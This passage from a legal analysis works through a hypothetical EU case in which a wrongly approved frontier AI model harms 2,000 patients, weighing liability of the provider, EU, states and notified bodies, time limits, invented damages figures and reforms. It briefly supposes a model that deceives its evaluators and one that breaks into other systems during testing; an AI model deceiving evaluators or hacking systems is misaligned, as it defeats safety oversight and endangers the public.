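| Damages from the provider | Three years from learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable | June 2032 |
| Damages from the EU | Five years from the damage | January 2034 |

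The deadline for seeking annulment of the approval passes eight months before anyone is injured. The claim against the provider also expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, unless the patients have already sued. After the accident, the deadline for suing the state is the shortest, and patients are likely to miss it if they wait to see how much the provider can pay.

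### Three ways to share the decision

Who besides the provider has to pay, and where, depends on how the law divides the work.

| | EU decides on a national evaluation | National authority decides under a binding EU board decision | Notified body acts for the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or certifying defendants | The EU for the approval, the state for the testing | The EU for what the board ordered, the state for what its authority decided or did itself | The EU, the notified body or both |
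| Court that reviews the approval | EU courts, including errors in the testing | EU courts for the board's decision, national courts for the rest | Probably the EU courts |
| Courts that award damages | General Court and national courts | General Court and national courts | General Court and national courts |
| What patients must prove about fault | A sufficiently serious breach by each authority, or less against the state if its law is more generous | The same, plus which authority settled the point that went wrong | A sufficiently serious breach by the EU, or whatever national law requires against the body |
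| Who could contest the approval beforehand | Provider, member states, main EU institutions | The same for the board's decision, and anyone whom national law allows to challenge the national approval | Provider, member states and main EU institutions if it is an EU act |

The provider appears in the last row because it might object to a refusal or to conditions on its approval. It has no reason to challenge an approval it wanted.

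### The EU decides on a national evaluation

Suppose a national institute tests the model and the Commission approves it, much as the EU authorises medicines. The patients' best evidence is page 40 of the report, because it shows that the Commission could see something compulsory was missing, just as Frontex could see that return decisions were missing. Their claim would be weaker if the law had required only "appropriate" testing.

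Causation would be harder to prove. The patients would have to show that a proper test would have revealed the problem and that the Commission would then have refused or restricted the model. The Commission could reply that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that a model might deceive its evaluators, both of which Anderljung and colleagues discuss.

Unlike most victims of a bad drug or a fraudulent factory, the patients can have an expert run the missing test later. If a copy of the model survives, the expert can give it internet access in a closed network and set it the same kind of task. If it breaks into another system in 30 attempts out of 1,000, the court has good evidence that the evaluators would have noticed something if they had run the test. The patients should ask a court early to preserve the model, because a bankrupt company's liquidators might sell or delete it.

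The claim against the state belongs in the courts of the country whose institute did the testing. Patients from the other three countries would have to sue there too, since states are generally immune from suit in foreign courts over their use of public powers. Meanwhile, the General Court might find the EU liable but wait for the national judgment before setting the amount of damages, as the Court of Justice did in the grain importers' case.

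Before the release, a patient or safety researcher who had somehow obtained the report could only write to the Commission. The EU courts would reject a lawsuit from either of them, as they did when a member of the public challenged the Covid-19 vaccines. A member state that distrusted the testing could sue, but it would have to read the report and file its case within two months.

### A national authority decides under a binding EU decision

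Suppose the authority in the provider's main EU country proposes to approve the model on condition that customers cannot connect it to the internet, because nobody has tested it with internet access. Other authorities object that this would make the model useless. An EU board settles the dispute by ordering approval without the condition, and the national authority complies.

The EU is liable for the board's order, and the national authority is not liable merely for carrying it out. But the authority is responsible for its own testing. It could argue that the missing test did no harm, because its condition would have kept patients safe if the board had not removed it. This is a good argument that could shift much of the blame to the EU. If the authority had never raised the problem and the board had ruled only on some other point, the blame would fall mainly on the state.

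The patients therefore need to know what the board decided. If the law requires the board to publish its decisions, as EU privacy law does, the patients can find out who removed the condition and why. If the board gave only informal advice, their claim against the EU would be much weaker.

This design gives outsiders the best chance of contesting the approval, because it ends with a national decision. In a country that lets associations challenge such decisions, a patients' group could go to a national court and ask it to refer the validity of the board's order to the Court of Justice. The group's chances would depend on the law of the country the provider chose for its main establishment.

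The overruled authority might also challenge the decision. Ireland's privacy regulator sued the board that had overruled it and lost, but the court did not rule that an overruled authority can never sue. The authority's government could also bring the case.

### A notified body tests for the Commission

In the last version, the EU extends the AI Act's joint procedure to models, and a private testing company evaluates the model on the Commission's behalf. The company makes the same mistake the national institute made.

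If the testing counts as the Commission's own, one claim in the General Court could cover the whole loss from the wrong approval. If it counts as the company's, the patients depend on national law, as the PIP claimants did, and on the company's insurance. To recover money from the Commission too, they would have to find a failure of its own, such as ignoring page 40.

The private tester's dependence on its customers is also a bigger problem for frontier models than for breast implants. If the Institute for Security and Technology is right that there are only about five frontier developers, a testing company would have only a handful of customers. Because the provider pays the notified body directly, a company that relied on one developer for a third of its income would have a reason not to insist on an expensive test. The Commission could reduce this problem by choosing the tester itself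 and rotating the work, but the patients could then also argue that the Commission had chosen badly.

Neither the patients nor a rival testing company that doubted the result could easily contest the approval beforehand. The state that designated the notified body could withdraw the designation, but that would be too late if the model was already in use.

### What the patients would receive

The patients' losses total €400 million, an average of €200,000 each. The provider and the maintenance firm together can pay €100 million, which leaves €300 million. Suppose the EU is 40% responsible for the wrong approval and the evaluating state 60%, and that the courts apply these shares to the remaining amount.

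| Invented figures, in millions of euros | Provider and maintenance firm | EU | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability, both claims succeed | 100 | 120 | 180 | 400 |
| Separate liability, national law bars the claim against the state | 100 | 120 | 0 | 220 |
| Joint and several liability, national law bars the claim against the state | 100 | 300 | 0 | 400 |

If national law bars the claim against the state, the patients recover €120 million under separate liability and €300 million under joint and several liability, in addition to what the provider side paid. The average patient receives a total of €110,000 under separate liability and the full €200,000 under joint and several liability.

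In this example the bar is the one-year time limit, which the patients missed while they pursued the provider. They could argue that such a short limit made compensation practically impossible, which EU law does not allow, but they had known about page 40 for the whole year. Other bars would affect both claims. For instance, if the approval law gave patients no right to careful testing, their EU-law claims against the state and the EU would both fail, and joint liability would not help them.

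Even when both claims succeed, the two shares may not add up to the full loss, because a different court sets each one. If the General Court put the EU's share at 30% and the national court put the state's at 50%, the patients would receive €90 million and €150 million, leaving €60 million uncompensated.

The EU courts might also reduce the sum that the EU and the state owe together, as the French courts did when they cut the State's liability for Mediator by 70% because of the manufacturer's misconduct. The EU and the state would then owe 30% of €400 million, or €120 million, and the EU's 40% of that would be €48 million. Because the claim against the state is barred, the patients would receive €148 million in total. A clause making the EU and the state jointly liable would raise this to €220 million but would not cover the part assigned to the bankrupt provider.

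With a notified body, the 60% share falls on a private company, which owes €180 million. If its insurance covers only €50 million and it has no other assets, the patients receive €170 million in total. If the EU courts treat the company's work as the Commission's, the EU owes the whole €300 million without any special clause. The courts' interpretation of "on behalf of the Commission" would then change what the patients receive by €130 million.

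### Reforms and what they would cost

A clause making the EU and the state jointly liable, like the one in the Europol Regulation, would be the most direct way to help the patients. EU legislators could add it to an approval law without changing the Treaties. In the example, the EU would pay €300 million first and then ask the state for €180 million, so taxpayers in other countries would help cover the state's share until it paid. The state might argue that its own time limit for claims had expired, so the clause would have to say that the state owes its share even if the victims can no longer sue it. Someone more neutral than Europol's Management Board should decide how much each side owes.

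Governments might resist a clause that could make them liable for the whole loss when they contributed little to it. A small country with a good testing institute might decline to evaluate models for the rest of the EU. The EU could respond by capping what it recovers from a state, but it would then pay more itself.

Making the EU the only public defendant would be simpler still, because the patients would not have to work out who had done what. The law would attribute the testing to the Commission, whoever carried it out. But the patients would have no other authority to sue if the General Court found no sufficiently serious breach, and that test is hard to meet. Legislators could lower the threshold for liability over approvals, though the Commission would probably object that this made it the insurer of the whole industry. The testers would also have less reason to be careful unless the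 Commission could recover money from them.

Letting one court hear every claim would prevent contradictory judgments and shares of liability that do not add up to 100%. But it would probably need a Treaty amendment, which every member state would have to ratify. The General Court is also badly suited to examining the medical files of 2,000 patients. An easier improvement would be an early ruling on whether the EU was at fault.

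A compensation fund would pay patients what the bankrupt company cannot. The Product Liability Directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. If five developers shared the missing €300 million equally, each would pay €60 million, or €6 million a year over ten years. Patients would not have to prove that any authority was at fault. An expert panel could assess each claim individually, as in France for victims of the drug Mediator.

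However, insurance works best when a fund has many contributors whose accidents are unrelated. A fund for frontier models would have very few, and one faulty model could injure people in every member state on the same day. A much larger accident would exhaust the fund, so the EU or the member states would have to guarantee the rest. Careful developers would also pay for careless ones unless the fund charged more for riskier models. Since national schemes are optional under the directive, patients in two of the four countries might get nothing unless the EU set up its own. A fund also would not establish who made the mistake, so legislators would still need to let the fund or the victims sue the authorities.

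General rules on EU administrative procedure could prevent some of these disputes by requiring authorities to keep proper records. ReNEUAL, a network of administrative lawyers that Hofmann helped to lead, published model rules in 2014, including some on how authorities assist each other and share information. For AI model approvals, such rules could require each authority to sign for the tests it ran, list any it skipped, and pass the whole file to the deciding body, which would have to explain why it accepted a gap like the one on page 40. This would take time, and it would give the patients evidence but no money. Since the EU has no general power over national administrative procedure, legislators would have to put the duties for national evaluators in the approval law itself.

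The same law could also give safety researchers and patients' groups a right to see the evaluation report and comment on it before the decision. Such a right might let a group challenge the approval in court, which the parents in the Translarna case could not do. Developers would object to the delay and to the risk of exposing trade secrets or details useful to hackers. The Commission could keep dangerous details confidential and set a comment period of a few weeks. Even with those limits, someone in the example might have asked why the evaluators had tested the model offline.
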